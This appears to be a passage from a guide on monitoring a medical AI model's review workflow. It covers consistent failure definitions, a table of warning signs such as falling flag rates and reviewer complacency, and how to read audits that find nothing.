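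The definition of a failure should stay the same between rounds. In Bennett and colleagues' liver study, failures made up 13% of the outlines used to set the cut-off but only 3% of those in the internal test. One radiologist had judged the first set, while a majority vote of three readers decided the second. By that radiologist's judgement alone, 10% of the outlines in the internal test were failures.

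### Signs of failure

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers rarely open flagged cases | Too many false alarms | A random sample of the unopened ones |
| The flag rate jumps | A new kind of input, or a changed form | Flags by site and by form version |
| The flag rate drops to almost zero | An update has disabled the detector | Known unfamiliar inputs, such as a child's scan sent to a model for adults |
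| Many cases get the same score | The software is filling in a missing field | The input values of those cases |
| Reviewers almost never override the model | They have stopped judging for themselves | Past cases that the model got wrong, placed in the queue |

An audit that keeps finding nothing can also be a bad sign. If the invented office read 100 random low-scored cases every week, it would have only about a 2% chance of going ten weeks without finding a miss. A run that long could mean that the model has improved or that the auditors have begun to skim. Adding a few known misses to their sample would help the office tell which.
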